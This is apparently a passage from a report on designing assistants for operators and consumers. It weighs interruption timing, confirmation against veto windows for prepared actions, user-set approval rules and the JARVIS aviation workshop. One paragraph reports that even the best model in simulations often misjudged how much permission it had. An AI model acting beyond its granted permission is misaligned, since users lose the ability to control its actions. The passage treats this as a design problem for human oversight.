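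Users can also overlook an announcement. In Walsh and colleagues' trial of suicide-risk alerts, the icon was much like a negotiated interruption, and clinicians who had only the icon decided to screen just 4 percent of patients. A doctor in the middle of an appointment is less likely to notice a quiet signal than a game player who expects interruptions.

A mediator can take the user's situation into account, as CODA tries to do when it chooses a mode. But the user then has to supervise the mediator as well, or trust it to pass on everything important.

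Scheduled updates are predictable, but they delay urgent messages. When updates come every 15 minutes, a message waits seven and a half minutes on average. If the grid assistant predicts the 14:20 overload just after its 14:00 update, the operator finds out at 14:15 and has five minutes left to respond.

The best method therefore depends on how much time is left. A grid assistant could interrupt immediately about an overload two minutes away, announce one 20 minutes away, and save tomorrow's congestion for a scheduled briefing. McFarlane's results support the first two choices, and the third is a reasonable extension of them.

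### Confirmation or a veto window

A veto window seems to demand less of the user than having to confirm every prepared action, but the saving is mostly in clicks.

Suppose a grid assistant prepares 12 switching actions an hour, ten good and two bad. The operator needs 30 seconds to check each action and five seconds to respond.

| Per hour | Confirmation | Veto window |
|---|---|---|
| Actions to check | 12 | 12 |
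| Responses needed | 10 approvals | 2 cancellations |
| Total time | 6 min 50 s | 6 min 10 s |
| If the operator never responds | 10 good actions don't happen | 2 bad actions happen |

The veto window cuts the number of responses from ten to two. But the operator still makes 12 decisions, because they have to check every action to find the two bad ones. In total, this saves 40 seconds an hour. The operator can save more time by not checking, but then both bad actions go ahead.

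The designs differ more when the operator is busy. Suppose phone calls make the operator miss a quarter of the announcements. With confirmation, an average of 2.5 good actions an hour don't happen on time. With a veto window, an average of 0.5 bad actions an hour go ahead. Since 2.5 is five times 0.5, the veto window is better when a bad action does less than five times as much harm as missing a good one.

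More generally, if q is the share of actions that are good, the veto window is better when

H / G < q / (1 − q)

At 99 percent accuracy, the limit rises from 5 to 99. A veto window could suit an accurate assistant that makes small, reversible changes, such as updating a transponder code. Even at that accuracy, it would be a poor choice for a switching action that could black out a city.

This calculation assumes that the operator catches every bad action when not on the phone. An operator who approves everything out of habit gets little protection from confirmation either. High volume is also a problem for both designs, because at 60 actions an hour, 30-second checks would take up half the operator's time.

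A user can make fewer decisions by approving a whole category of actions in advance. If eight of 12 actions are routine and of a type the user has already approved, only four need checking. This works only if the category is narrow enough that its actions carry similar risks.

### What consumer assistants let users set

OpenAI's Dots use a version of this approach, with rules that block actions or require approval. Such rules fit the finding that people want more control over some tasks than others. Someone might let an assistant add calendar reminders without asking but want to approve every purchase.

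But users have to foresee which actions need a rule, and many probably won't until something goes wrong. It would be safer to require approval for consequential actions from the start and let users relax the requirement. A rule is also more dependable if ordinary software enforces it rather than the language model, because even the best model in the simulations often misjudged how much permission it had.

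Shared assistants need rules about whose approval they need. Google's study of agents in workplace teams found that the agents disrupted unwritten rules between colleagues. One person's approval may not be enough for a message that affects ten people.

### Dilemmas in the JARVIS workshop

Designers of aviation assistants face many of the same choices. JARVIS is a European project that is developing assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports. Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues asked 20 people from the project, including managers, engineers and human factors specialists, about their main concerns.

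Human-centered design was the most common topic, with 15 mentions. Participants wanted to give users enough information to benefit from the assistant without overwhelming them. Trust was second, with 11 mentions. Topics included how to create trust, measure it and repair it after a failure.

Participants were also unsure whether the operator or the assistant should start a transfer of tasks. The operator could delegate with a simple command, or the assistant could estimate the operator's workload and offer help that the operator may decline. Participants agreed that delegating should take very little effort, because otherwise it isn't worth doing. The Army experiment supports letting the operator decline, but it doesn't show who should start the transfer.

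Some questioned whether they wanted a teammate at all, and one asked, "Do we want an AI teammate or do we want a smart system?" They described their present assistants as clever tools for delivering information and wanted to test intermediate steps first. They also asked who would be responsible if the automation suddenly failed. That question is particularly difficult with a veto window, because the operator may never have seen the action that caused the damage.

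The workshop is useful for finding dilemmas but not for ranking them. It lasted only 25 minutes, and groups competed to list as many challenges as possible, so a topic with 15 mentions may simply be easier to think of than one with four.

### Trade-offs

The last column shows whether the evidence comes from experiments or from designers' judgment, including calculations like those above.

| Design choice | Main gain | Main cost | Basis |
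|---|---|---|---|
| User sets the level of help | More confidence and sense of autonomy | Users may leave an unsuitable setting in place | Gain: experiments by Sauer and colleagues and Rieth and colleagues. Cost: judgment |
| System adds help after poor performance | Help goes to people who are struggling | More workload, fatigue and anxiety | Gain: judgment. Cost: experiment by Sauer and colleagues |
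| System asks before taking over | Better understanding of the situation | An extra decision each time | Gain: experiment by Vogl and colleagues. Cost: judgment, since measured workload didn't rise |
| System displays its status and limits | Possibly better prediction and multitasking | More to read, possibly poorer understanding | Experiment by Vogl and colleagues, whose averages and conclusions conflict |
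| Agent follows stated wishes about approval | Avoids a sharp loss of trust | More questions for users who want to approve everything | Gain: experiment with simulated records in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*. Cost: judgment |
| Agent works overnight | Protects the user's focus | Nobody can correct it midway | Gain: choices in imagined situations. Cost: judgment |
| User decides when to take an interruption | Best results overall | Small delays, and users may miss the announcement | Experiments by McFarlane and by Walsh and colleagues |
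| Messages arrive on a schedule | Predictable interruptions | Urgent messages may arrive too late | Judgment |
| Veto window replaces confirmation | Fewer responses, and good actions go ahead when the user is busy | Bad actions go ahead too | Judgment |
| User approves categories in advance | Fewer decisions | Users must foresee the risks | Judgment |
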